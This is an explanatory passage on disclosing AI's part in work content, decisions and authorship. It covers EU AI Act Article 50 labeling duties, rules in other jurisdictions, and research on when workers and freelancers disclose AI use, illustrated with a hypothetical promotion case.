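# Disclosing AI's part in work: content, decisions and authorship

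## What it means to disclose AI's part in a piece of work

AI disclosure means telling someone that AI took part in making a piece of content or a decision. The content might be a report, a news photograph or a computer program, and the decision might be whom to hire or promote. Publishers, online platforms and governments began to ask for disclosure around 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had let anyone produce fluent text. AI use at work has since become common. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of US employees, found that in August 2026, 16% used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing.

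Suppose Dana, a claims handler at an insurance company, is up for promotion. Her manager, who has to write a report on her, pastes his notes into a chatbot, asks for two pages and a recommendation, changes a few sentences and signs. A promotion committee reads the report alongside the HR software's ranking of all eight candidates. Dana is ranked fifth and does not get the job. These are ordinary uses of AI. *The Future of Work is Blended, Not Hybrid*, a 2025 paper on mixed human and AI work, lists employee evaluations and report writing among the things that AI influences.

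Someone in this story could disclose three different things: AI's part in the content, in the decision and in the authorship. In the content, the chatbot turned rough notes into most of the prose. In the decision, the software ranked the candidates and the chatbot proposed the recommendation that the manager kept. As for authorship, the report has the manager's name at the bottom, but the assessment may or may not be his.

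AI's part in the wording can be very different from its part in the judgments. If the manager had made every judgment himself and asked the chatbot only to turn his points into paragraphs, AI would have had a large part in the wording and almost none in the assessment. If he had asked the chatbot whether Dana was ready and then typed up its answer in his own words, the reverse would be true. The finished page would look much the same in both cases. Ye (2026) makes the general point in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person can write every sentence while the system supplies the central angle, and a system can write most of the text while carrying out a person's plan.

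### Disclosure, attribution, marking, notice, explanation

Lawmakers use the word "disclosure" loosely, so people who write or follow rules about it need more precise terms. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 bills and laws, nearly all American, and found that the word sometimes means a statement by the user and sometimes a signal that the AI model's supplier builds into the model's output. One California law includes a "latent" disclosure, which is present in the content but not apparent to someone looking at it.

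Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, define disclosure in the narrow sense as indicating whether AI was involved at all. Dana's manager would disclose by adding "I used a chatbot to write this" at the foot of the report. Such a statement is a label if a person can see or hear it without special tools.

Attribution goes further by identifying which part of the work, or which role in making it, belongs to the AI and which to the person. Here the manager would write that the chatbot drafted the summary from his notes and that the ratings are his own. In a later paper, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) add that giving credit is one motive for disclosing and that attribution is a common way to do it, which helps explain why people conflate the terms.

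Marking means putting a machine-readable sign into a file or text to show that AI made or altered it. Google has marked text from its Gemini app since 2024 with a watermark called SynthID-Text, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on public hostility to AI. This kind of watermark is a pattern that an algorithm can detect but a reader ordinarily cannot. The promotion committee would therefore learn nothing from it unless somebody ran a detector, and even then they would learn only that a model had probably produced the words, not whether the manager had read them.

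Notice is a message to workers or applicants that AI plays a part in decisions about them. The company would give notice by telling all eight candidates in writing, before the round opened, that software would rank them. An explanation covers one decision about one person. Dana would get an explanation if the company told her that the software had ranked her fifth largely because she closed few cases in the spring, and how much weight the committee gave the ranking. A company can give good notice even if nobody on its staff could explain a particular decision.

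### What a disclosure is for

People ask for disclosure for at least four reasons, and the information that satisfies one of them is often useless for another.

The committee wants to know how far it can rely on the report, and for that, what the manager checked matters more than the fact that a chatbot wrote it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked knowledge workers at Microsoft an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the responses, 63.6% mentioned that the sender should read and verify the work first. Only 11.9% mentioned saying that AI was involved and how much, and 4.8% mentioned saying what the sender had checked. Because the question was open, these figures count what came to mind, not how many people would agree if asked directly, and everyone worked for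 one technology company. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that these workers cared more about the checking than about being told of it.

Fourteen of them were angry about a kind of disclosure that makes matters worse, in which AI-written work arrives with a request to verify it. One complained that the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME". Dana's manager could write a more useful note by saying that he had compared the case numbers with the claims system but had not checked the summary of customer feedback. The committee would then know what still needed checking. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) argues that readers cannot tell from a bare statement such as "AI was used in manuscript preparation" what the AI did, where, how much, or whether anyone reviewed the result.

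A second reason to disclose AI's part is to establish who answers for the work, which takes more than a name on it. Ye warns of "unowned judgment", in which AI has shaped an evaluation or a claim and no person or institution is ready to stand behind it. In his example from peer review, one reviewer uses a model to polish the wording of his own review, while another submits objections that the model came up with and that he could not defend. Asking whether they used AI would not distinguish them, because both would have to say yes.

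Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgments that matter and require a person at each one to be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome and take charge of correcting it. In Dana's case, that judgment is the recommendation. It is hard to say how much this would achieve, because Ye argues from two cases and does not test the idea. Ye cites research on "moral crumple zones", where blame falls on the nearest person even though they had little real control. A company that demands a signature as a formality could create one, since a manager can sign anything.

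Even a full record of the work cannot settle who is answerable for it. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) designed a workshop exercise to show this in *Nobody Did This*. Participants receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every exchange with AI agents. They have to work out who had the idea for the report's framing, whose view won when two colleagues disagreed, which contributions survived the AI's rewriting, and who should be accountable if the main claim turns out to be wrong. The organizers expected the log to give no definite answers. They also built the materials themselves, so the exercise illustrates their view but does not prove it, and a better log might well help with the first three questions. More logging would not answer the last one, because who should be accountable depends on what people have undertaken to do.

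Credit is the third reason, and it does depend on who had the ideas, who directed the work and who did the drudgery. It's also where disclosure can hurt. In 13 experiments summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people trust someone less once that person discloses using AI. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists used AI to draft, summarize and translate but were reluctant to discuss it with colleagues, who might take it for laziness. Such a journalist may have checked every fact and stand behind every line, yet still lose credit when the AI's part comes out. Disclosure can therefore make clear who is responsible for a piece of work while reducing the credit that person gets for it.

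Finally, a person affected by a decision may want to object to it. To do so, Dana needs to know that software ranked her, what information it used, how much the ranking counted, and who can change the result. It matters little to her that a chatbot wrote the second paragraph, unless that paragraph contains the mistake that led to the decision against her.

If the manager's report had only a single label at its foot, "Written with AI assistance", the committee would learn that it should be careful but not which parts of the report need care. The label would not make anyone new answerable, because the manager had already signed the report. He might lose some credit for an assessment that was wholly his own. The label would also do nothing for Dana, who never sees the report.

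*More Human or More AI?*, a 2026 study of how news organizations show AI's role, notes that a label's effectiveness depends on whether it is meant to explain how someone made the content or to warn of its possible consequences. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a "specification gap" between a transparency rule's stated goal and the information it requires. They write about the data that companies use to train AI models. A California law, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data include copyrighted material, but a novelist who wants to know whether her book was included would need a way to search the data for it. The same kind of gap can arise when people disclose AI's part in a piece of work.

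If everything went into one very long disclosure, the committee would have to search for the two sentences it needs. Ye also warns that detailed records of how people work can become a means of surveillance or encourage crude judgments about effort.

### Who owes what to whom

Six parties have a stake in a disclosure. EU law calls two of them the "provider", which supplies the AI system, and the "deployer", which uses it in its work. In Dana's case, the deployer is her employer. Some of the duties below are already law in some places, and others are only good manners.

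| Party | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's supplier | A mark in the output that others can detect | Anyone who later handles the output |
| The person who used AI | A proper check, then a statement of what AI did and what the check covered | The reader |
| The employer | Clear rules, and a safe way to admit to using AI | Its staff |
| The employer | Notice that AI plays a part in decisions | The people it decides about |
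| The reader | A judgment of the work on its merits | The person who used AI |
| The decision-maker | An explanation and a way to object | The person decided about |

Of the six, only the person the decision is about has no duty to disclose anything, and that person depends on all the others. If the manager does not mention the chatbot, even a willing committee cannot tell Dana about it. The supplier cannot fill this gap, because it can mark the text but cannot know whether the manager rewrote or checked it.

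The same person or group can also appear in more than one row. The committee is both a reader of the report and a decision-maker when it votes. The manager owes the committee an honest account because he used AI, and he probably owes Dana something too, because his recommendation strongly influenced the decision in her case.

The parties do not agree about these duties. In an experiment in which 727 people judged invented situations, Fang and colleagues found that readers were more likely to think disclosure necessary than writers, who would have to do the disclosing. Among the Microsoft workers, 50 rejected or reversed the idea of special disclosure, some because AI use had become too ordinary to mention and some because they held employers responsible for requiring or rewarding it. An employer that pushes its staff to use AI and leaves them to face the consequences of admitting it encourages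 them to stay silent. But 58 workers objected to co-workers who hand personal messages over to AI or who use it to profile, rank or evaluate colleagues without their knowledge. The objection to secret evaluation is a demand for notice from co-workers as much as from the company.

### How the question arose

People have long credited their human collaborators, and academic journals already had rules about who counts as an author. Generative AI forced publishers and platforms to decide how to treat a contributor that is not a person. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter introduced an early platform rule in August 2023, when it began requiring creators to be specific about how they use AI in their projects, as *How to Disclose?* (2026) recounts. Legislators were also working on disclosure at the time. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) cites an AI Disclosure Act of 2023 in the United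 States and the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and explores what people would want to know from the disclosures required under the EU act.

By 2025 AI disclosure had its own research community. On June 23, 2025, CHIWORK, an annual symposium on human-computer interaction and work, hosted a half-day workshop on the subject in Amsterdam and online. CHIWORK's *Call For Participation* (2025) listed questions about what disclosure and attribution mean, who owns work that a person and an AI made together, who is accountable for harm, and whether disclosure rules might favor some workers over others. Topics of the talks included how patients and clinicians see AI-written medical notes and whether readers penalize writers for disclosing AI use. One organizer's project page, *AI Disclosure*, covers decisions as well as content, and treats ownership, accountability and trust as separate topics to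 investigate.

The tone has since become more doubtful. *Who bears the cost of honesty?* (2026), a workshop planned for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, was based on the premise that disclosure stigmatizes people who use AI, and minoritized groups most of all. Imteyaz and colleagues prepared their exercise for another conference, in October 2026, under the heading "the documentation trap". Governments have meanwhile gone ahead with disclosure rules, and since August 2026 EU law has required AI providers to mark the content their systems generate.

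## What the law requires for content made with AI

The EU's marking rule is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026 and contains the EU's main duties to disclose AI's part in content. An employer can work through the article by asking four questions: whether the system interacts with people, whether it generates content, whether the content is a deepfake, and whether the content is text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. If the answer to more than one is yes, all the corresponding duties apply.

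The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, explain how it interprets each duty in Article 50, with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce it as well as for companies. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code that the Commission published on June 10, describes practical ways to carry out the marking and labeling duties.

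| Question | Who owes the duty | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system talk to people? | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The first interaction |
| Does it generate audio, images, video or text? | Provider | Mark the output and offer a way to detect the mark | When the system goes on the market or into use |
| Is the content a deepfake? | Deployer | Label it | The first time a person sees or hears it |
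| Is it text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest? | Deployer | Label it, unless the human-review exception applies | The first time a person reads it |

Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories from biometric data such as their faces. This duty matters less at work, where the AI Act largely bans emotion recognition.

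The employer is usually the deployer. An employee who uses a chatbot on the employer's instructions is not a separate deployer. The employer is also a provider if it builds a chatbot for its own staff, or retrains another company's system and runs it under its own name. A company that hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is neither a deployer nor a provider.

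### Does the system talk to people?

By the start of the first exchange, providers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems must make clear to users that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission does not accept disclosure through a sentence in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general notice that a website uses AI. The system must also identify itself as AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

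The duty applies only when a person is in direct contact with the AI. If a customer service worker drafts a reply with AI and sends it, the customer is dealing with the worker, so the provider owes no notice. But a company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that an employee could have stepped in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a notice unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them.

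Providers can skip the notice when it is obvious, with almost no room for doubt, that the system is AI. This exception covers an internal HR or IT helper if its users are trained staff who know it is AI, and a coding assistant available only to professional developers. It does not cover a help-desk chatbot that customers might mistake for a person.

The same duty covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying and answering email. According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose both that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Article 50 mentions only the first requirement, but the Commission adds the second because people need to know who authorized the agent and who is responsible for its actions. For example, knowing that an order came from an AI agent is of little use to a supplier who doesn't know which customer is ordering.

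When providers cannot know in advance whom an agent will meet, as is often the case, they must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as asking for authorization or reporting a result, and when it relies on material from another AI system. The Commission suggests that agents could carry electronic credentials so that recipients could check who authorized them.

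### Does it generate content?

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect the mark. This duty also covers content that mixes human and AI work, but it does not apply to a worker who pastes a chatbot's paragraphs into a report.

One exception that matters in offices is standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication by correcting its grammar, readability or format. The exception doesn't cover edits that materially change the content's meaning, style or intent. The European Commission treats transcriptions and AI translations as minor changes that need no mark, but says summaries need one. If a clerk uses AI to translate a German complaint into English, the AI provider need not mark the translation, but it must mark an English summary of the complaint.

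The line between minor and larger changes is hard to draw for a request such as "tidy up this email", which might produce three corrected commas or a new email. A provider whose system does both only has to mark outputs that go beyond minor changes, so it must judge the output rather than the request.

Source code needs no mark either, because it is meant for a computer to run. The exception also covers comments inside the code, database queries and configuration files. Very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, are exempt too.

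The exception for closed-loop use inside an organization is narrow. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or instructions for repairing a machine. Only a limited group of professionals, chosen in advance, may see it. Nobody may intend to share it outside the organization, which needs safeguards such as access controls to prevent that. A factory's maintenance tool could meet these conditions, but a general chatbot that writes memos for the HR department could not, since the memos are not technical. A separate allowance covers drafts in film, game and advertising production, where only the final output needs a mark.

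### Is the content a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content, made or altered with AI, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not cover text. The deployer must label a deepfake in a way that people can notice without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

The European Commission reads the definition of a deepfake broadly. It covers content made without any intent to deceive, and realistic depictions of people who don't exist but plausibly could. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive who congratulates employees on the year's results. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is also counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and ordinary color correction do not. For evidently artistic, satirical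 or fictional works, deployers may use a less intrusive label that does not spoil the work.

### Is it text published to inform the public?

Deployers must label text only if it is published, is meant to inform its readers, and concerns a matter of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments worth debating.

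The European Commission includes investor reports on a listed company's website in the disclosure requirement. It excludes ordinary product descriptions unless they make claims about health, safety or sustainability. It also excludes a consultant's advice to a client, professional correspondence and anything that stays on a company's internal network.

Text that passes all three tests still doesn't need a label if two conditions are met. First, someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it. A reviewer must know the subject and deliberately examine the substance, at minimum checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on its substance and does so in practice. Second, a person or organization must hold legal responsibility for the publication, and readers must be able to find out easily who that is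 and how to contact them.

The Commission lists a reviewed AI translation of an article among the texts that don't need a label. This suggests that a publisher would need to label an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest, even though the AI provider did not have to mark it.

Deployers can lose the exception if the review is too superficial. A spelling check does not count, nor does an editorial policy that nobody applies, a review by a second AI system, or approval by someone who has not engaged with the content. Deployers can also lose the exception if AI makes substantive changes after the review. For example, if an editor approves an article and a website tool then rewrites its opening to suit phone readers, the approval no longer covers what readers see. The publisher must then label the article or have someone review it again.

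The main objection to this exception is that it lets most of the AI text the public reads go unlabeled. Newspapers, companies and public agencies normally check what they publish. A newspaper could have a chatbot draft every article and an editor check each one, and never tell its readers. Labels would then appear mainly on sites that don't check their text, whose owners are probably the least likely to comply.

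The reply is that review and responsibility are more useful to readers than a label. A reader who finds a mistake in a reviewed article can complain to someone responsible for it, which is close to Ye's idea that a person should own each important judgment. Under the Commission's standard, a quick glance also does not count as review. And if publishers labeled everything made with any help from AI, readers would probably soon stop noticing the labels.

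I find that a good answer for readers who want to know whom to hold responsible.

An editor's check can make a text more reliable, but it cannot change how the text originated, so it does less for readers who want to know where the text came from. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the label's purpose as informing people of the content's artificial origin, not of its trustworthiness.

The reply also depends on the reviews taking place. Non-media organizations that sign the Code must have a policy for human review or editorial control and must name whoever holds editorial responsibility, but they need not document the review of any particular text. An inspector who suspected that nobody had read an article might find a sound policy but little evidence of whether anyone had followed it.

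### Four pieces of office work

If an operations manager has a chatbot draft a memo about new shift patterns and posts it on the company's internal network, the chatbot's provider must mark the text. The employer does not have to label it, because an internal memo is not published. If the manager writes the memo himself and uses the chatbot only to correct his grammar, the provider does not have to mark it either.

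A press release is published, so whether an AI-written one needs a label depends on its subject and on who checked it. A release recalling a faulty child seat concerns a matter of public interest because it is about consumer safety, while one announcing a new shade of running shoe probably does not. If a chatbot wrote the recall notice, the company must label it unless someone who understands the fault has checked the facts and the company takes responsibility for publishing it. If the web team then has AI add a "key points" box, someone has to review the box too.

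A safety training video narrated in a clone of the site director's voice is a deepfake, even if only employees hear it, and the employer must tell them the voice is AI-generated. Bontcheva and colleagues say that for internal videos, this notice can appear on the training platform or in the room, as long as employees get it before the video starts. The notice does not replace any consent the employer needs from the director. A realistic stock voice would probably require a notice too, because a deepfake does not have to imitate a real person.

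The last item is an email that an agent sends to a supplier to negotiate a delivery date. The email must show that it comes from AI and name the company the agent is acting for, for example in a line at the top. The agent's provider must build this in, and Article 50 places no matching duty on a company that only uses the agent. If an employee reads the agent's draft properly and sends it herself, the email needs no notice because the supplier is dealing with her. An employee who approves forty drafts with one click has hardly reviewed them, so those emails should still carry the notice.

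Only the video needs a label from the employer regardless of the details. The result would be the same as for the memo for much other office writing, including meeting minutes, client advice, most correspondence and the report on Dana. Article 50 did not require her manager to tell the promotion committee about the chatbot. Separate rules on decisions about people govern the software that ranked her.

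### Marks, icons, dates and fines

Providers who sign the Code will generally mark content in two ways, with signed information attached to the file and a watermark in the content itself, because no single technique is yet reliable enough. Plain text cannot carry attached information, so a watermark is enough there. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), which includes many work emails.

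Providers must also offer detection tools, generally free of charge. They may limit text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because watermarks in plain text are less reliable. Dana's promotion committee might therefore be unable to check the manager's report for a mark.

Deployers who sign the Code can use a free EU icon showing the letters "AI", with the word "generated" or "modified" where it applies, or an equivalent label of their own. The icon or label must be visible without clicking on anything. Signatories must also document how they label content, make the relevant staff aware of the rules and correct labeling failures that others report with good grounds. These internal processes scale with the size of the organization.

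On July 8 the Commission endorsed the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, followed on July 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. By November 18 the Code had 266 signatories; 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the providers' section. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. National authorities can still investigate what a signatory does in practice, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

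The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2, 2026, until December 2 to start marking output. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of this grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The grace period never covered the duties to identify chatbots or to label deepfakes and published text. Deployers need not label what they published before August 2, but the labeling rule does apply to a text that AI wrote in July and a company published in September.

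Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

### California, China and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act applies to makers of publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved its start to August 2, 2026. These companies must build a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text, so it would not affect a memo, press release or email written with AI.

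China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text. They require visible labels on several kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the file data. Platforms must check for the hidden labels, and people who post AI-generated content must declare it. The Measures have no equivalent of the EU's human-review exception, so a company that posted the recall notice on a Chinese platform would have to declare the AI's part even if an engineer had checked every line.

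South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI products or services must tell users in advance that the products or services use AI. They must also label the output, with a clearer notice for sound, images or video that people could easily mistake for reality. As in California, the duty applies to the business that offers the AI service, so a company that only uses a chatbot to write its own reports does not have to label them under the act.

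## Deciding which uses must be disclosed

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, as with an internal memo or the report on Dana, an employer has to decide which uses of AI its staff must disclose. The rule it picks is its threshold. It could require staff to disclose every use, only uses for listed tasks, only uses above a set level of AI contribution, or any use that would leave the reader feeling misled if it weren't disclosed.

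### Every use, or a list of tasks

If people must disclose every use of AI, they don't have to judge whether each use mattered. This is an advantage because people who may lose trust by disclosing have a reason to judge leniently.

Hardly anyone could comply with a rule to disclose every use of AI, because AI is now built into so many tools. A manager who typed every word of Dana's report himself might still have used predictive text and a search engine that summarizes its results. Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* describes a hospital that uses AI to choose its supplier of hand sanitizer, and argues that nobody needs a label about that on every bottle, which seems right. Staff would probably ignore such a rule or paste the same disclosure into everything, and neither response helps a reader find the report that needs care.

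A list of tasks is easier to follow. Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use* exempts routine work such as grammar corrections, text clean-up and ordinary charts. Where disclosure is warranted, Emory asks for a visible statement on public material and leaves internal messages to the writer's discretion. EU law has a similar exception for standard editing. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, go further, arguing that compulsory disclosure of writing help is unnecessary and counterproductive. Some of them had earlier argued that it should be compulsory.

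Lists fail because one name can cover very different uses. Suppose a list exempts "summarizing" from disclosure. Dana's manager could have a chatbot condense his own notes, which he knows well, or two hundred customer comments that he has never read. In the second case, nobody at the company knows whether the summary is right.

### How much AI contributed

A threshold based on AI's contribution better captures the difference between those two summaries. In research publishing, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) argue in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* that disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is intentional and substantial. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a paper on helping researchers write disclosure statements, puts the threshold at "any meaningful use" beyond basic proofreading. Words like "substantial" and "meaningful" are hard to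 apply because AI can contribute wording, ideas or judgments, and a person has to decide which of them counts.

Fang and colleagues tested when ordinary readers and writers think AI use needs to be disclosed. In their experiment, 727 people in the United States each read one invented situation and answered yes or no to whether the writer needed to disclose using AI. Some imagined reading the text and others imagined writing it. The situations covered six kinds of text, including a cover letter, a software tutorial and a travel blog, and all made clear that no rule forbade AI.

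The researchers also varied four facts about how the writer had used AI:

- **Replaceability:** whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI.
- **Effort:** how much time and work the writer put in.
- **Intentionality:** whether the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI toward it, or let the AI take the lead.
- **Directness:** whether much of the AI's output went into the text with few changes, or served only as a reference.

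They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each fact changes the odds of a "yes". The percentages below are converted from its coefficients.

| Change in the situation | Coefficient | Odds of calling disclosure necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Participant imagines writing instead of reading | −1.593 | 80% lower |
| Writer could have managed without AI | −0.756 | 53% lower |
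| Writer steered the AI toward a clear plan | −1.239 | 71% lower |
| Much of the AI's output went in nearly unchanged | +0.939 | 2.6 times as high |
| Writer put in a lot of effort | −0.055 | 5% lower, easily due to chance |

Odds differ from percentages of people. If 80% of readers thought disclosure was necessary in some situation, the odds would be 4 to 1, and odds 80% lower would mean that about 45% of writers thought so.

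In the model, the four facts can affect readers and writers differently, so the last four rows apply to readers, and the first row applies to a text that is low on all four. This matters most for intentionality. When the writer steers the AI, the odds fall by 71% among readers but rise by about a third among writers (−1.239 + 1.547 = +0.308). The gap between readers and writers then almost disappears (−1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046). The gap is widest when the AI takes the lead, which is when readers most want to know.

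The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the writers' rise is small enough that it could be. Perhaps a writer who directs the AI closely is more aware of having used it. Fang and colleagues attribute the general gap partly to self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for good results.

Participants gave almost no weight to hard work on the prompts, which is useful to know when drafting a rule because many people assume that such work earns an exemption. The text's purpose had no detectable effect either, although 129 participants brought it up when explaining their answers.

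These are opinions about imagined situations, most of them outside the workplace. The replaceability result is also somewhat uncertain, because the "high" and "low" wordings in the paper's appendix are the reverse of the definition in its main text. If the appendix is right, the effect runs in the other direction.

Whether the writer could have done the work without AI would be an awkward test in any case, because only the writer knows the answer and writers have their own feelings about it. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that did not. Asked if they could have done the task without AI, 42% said "definitely yes" for the work that felt like theirs and 63% for the work that didn't. Some people were proudest of things they could never have made alone, such as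 illustrations for a children's book. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks. Still, it suggests that people who disclose only the work that doesn't feel like theirs would leave out some of the work in which AI mattered most.

The simplest threshold based on contribution is a percentage, such as requiring disclosure when AI wrote more than a fifth of the text. But AI's share is hard to measure, and it would be zero if Dana's manager rewrote a chatbot's verdict on her in his own words.

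### Whether the reader would feel misled

Oregon has adopted a threshold that would cover the retyped answer. According to the State of Oregon's *User disclosure mechanism* (2026), "If someone would reasonably feel misled without disclosure, disclosure is required." Staff are to ask whether a reasonable person would feel misled on learning later that AI was involved.

The rule took effect on June 16 as part of the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026). The policy covers generative AI and AI agents in state agencies other than those of the Secretary of State and the State Treasurer, but excludes predictive text, map directions and search results. The state's earlier interim guidance had only recommended disclosure on external documents, at each agency's discretion.

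Oregon adds examples to the general test. Staff must disclose that AI transcribed a whole meeting or translated a document. They must also disclose AI's part in content for people outside the agency. They do not have to disclose that they brainstormed with AI before drafting, or that AI suggested edits to a document that a person mostly wrote. For anything between these examples, Oregon tells staff, "Use your best judgment."

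American medical law has long used a similar standard. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that under informed consent, clinicians must disclose what would be material to a reasonable patient's decision. Materiality is arguably a better standard than surprise for work too, because a use of AI can be important without being surprising. Nobody on Dana's committee would be surprised that software transcribed her interview, but they would still want to know if no one had corrected the transcript.

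The table applies the four thresholds to four things Dana's manager might do. The task list used here exempts only editing and formatting.

| Use of AI | Every use | Task list | Share of AI wording | Reader would feel misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the grammar of his report | Disclose | No | No | No |
| Drafts the report from his notes | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Judges whether Dana is ready, and he retypes the answer | Disclose | Disclose | No | Disclose |
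| Transcribes her interview word for word | Disclose | Disclose | Unclear, since the words are the speakers' | Disclose, by Oregon's example |

Oregon's test and this task list both give sensible answers in all four cases. But the list would require disclosure of every use it doesn't exempt, however trivial, while Oregon's test can separate trivial uses from important ones, including uses nobody foresaw. The weakness of Oregon's test is that writers have to apply it themselves, and they see less need for disclosure than readers do.

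Writers also differ in how readily they consider disclosure necessary. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of how much a person valued openness about AI multiplied the odds of calling disclosure necessary by about 8.5. Each extra point of AI literacy, meaning skill and confidence with the tools, cut those odds by about 40%. The researchers treat these results as exploratory. If they hold up, a policy of "use your best judgment" will draw the most disclosures from employees who most value openness and fewer from the most AI-literate.

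Oregon is still developing its disclosure rules for higher-risk uses, where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

### What freelancers assume and clients expect

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how well people at work guess what their readers want to know. They looked at freelancers and the clients who hire them through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Freelancers suit this question because most have no employer's policy to follow and must work out each client's wishes for themselves.

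The researchers interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100 more. They also asked 145 clients matching questions, and asked them to share their AI policy or write one if they had none. They then showed these policies to another 100 freelancers, each of whom read five and said what they thought the client meant.

Most freelancers (79%) used AI in their work. The interviews revealed five approaches to disclosing it.

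| Approach | Freelancers (of 41) | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 3 | Keep quiet, because AI is "just a tool" or because they fear losing trust |
| Passive | 16 | Tell the client only if asked, usually in general terms |
| Situational | 8 | Decide by project, disclosing more when the work is sensitive |
| Qualified | 9 | Disclose, but stress that AI only helped and that the decisions were theirs |
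| Proactive | 5 | Mention AI in the proposal, the contract or a note with the work |

In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. More than half of freelancers (53.8%) thought disclosure unnecessary, compared with 40.7% of clients. The difference in attitudes was statistically significant and small to moderate (Cohen's *d* = 0.41, meaning the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart).

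Freelancers stayed quiet mainly for reasons other than fear. Many found it awkward to raise the subject, and one said that "it feels like either your boss is micromanaging or you are being annoying". Others thought the client already knew. Nearly two-thirds (63.5%) believed that clients could spot AI use most of the time, and one took a client's silence as a yes. Clients rated their own ability to spot it at 3.11 out of 5, barely above the midpoint. The platforms offered no detection tools.

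So a freelancer could apply Oregon's test in good faith, conclude that the client would not feel misled because the client could tell AI was used, and be wrong. But the figures don't support disclosing everything either, since about three-quarters of clients did not expect to hear about AI unless they asked. The researchers also surveyed clients and freelancers as separate groups, not as people who had worked together, so the gap may be smaller among colleagues who talk every day.

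### Why "minor" and "major" don't work

Freelancers said they would follow rules if they had any, but written policies may not solve the problem. The policies that clients supplied fell into five types, from no AI at all to full automation. In between, some allowed AI for "minor" tasks and others for "major" ones.

Clients and freelancers agreed that proofreading and grammar checks were minor tasks, but they disagreed about others. Freelancers considered drafting emails minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Clients always considered generating ideas a major task, but many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. For data analysis, freelancers looked at whether the data were sensitive, while clients looked at the person's job, so clients could consider the same chart a minor task for an office assistant and a major one for a data scientist.

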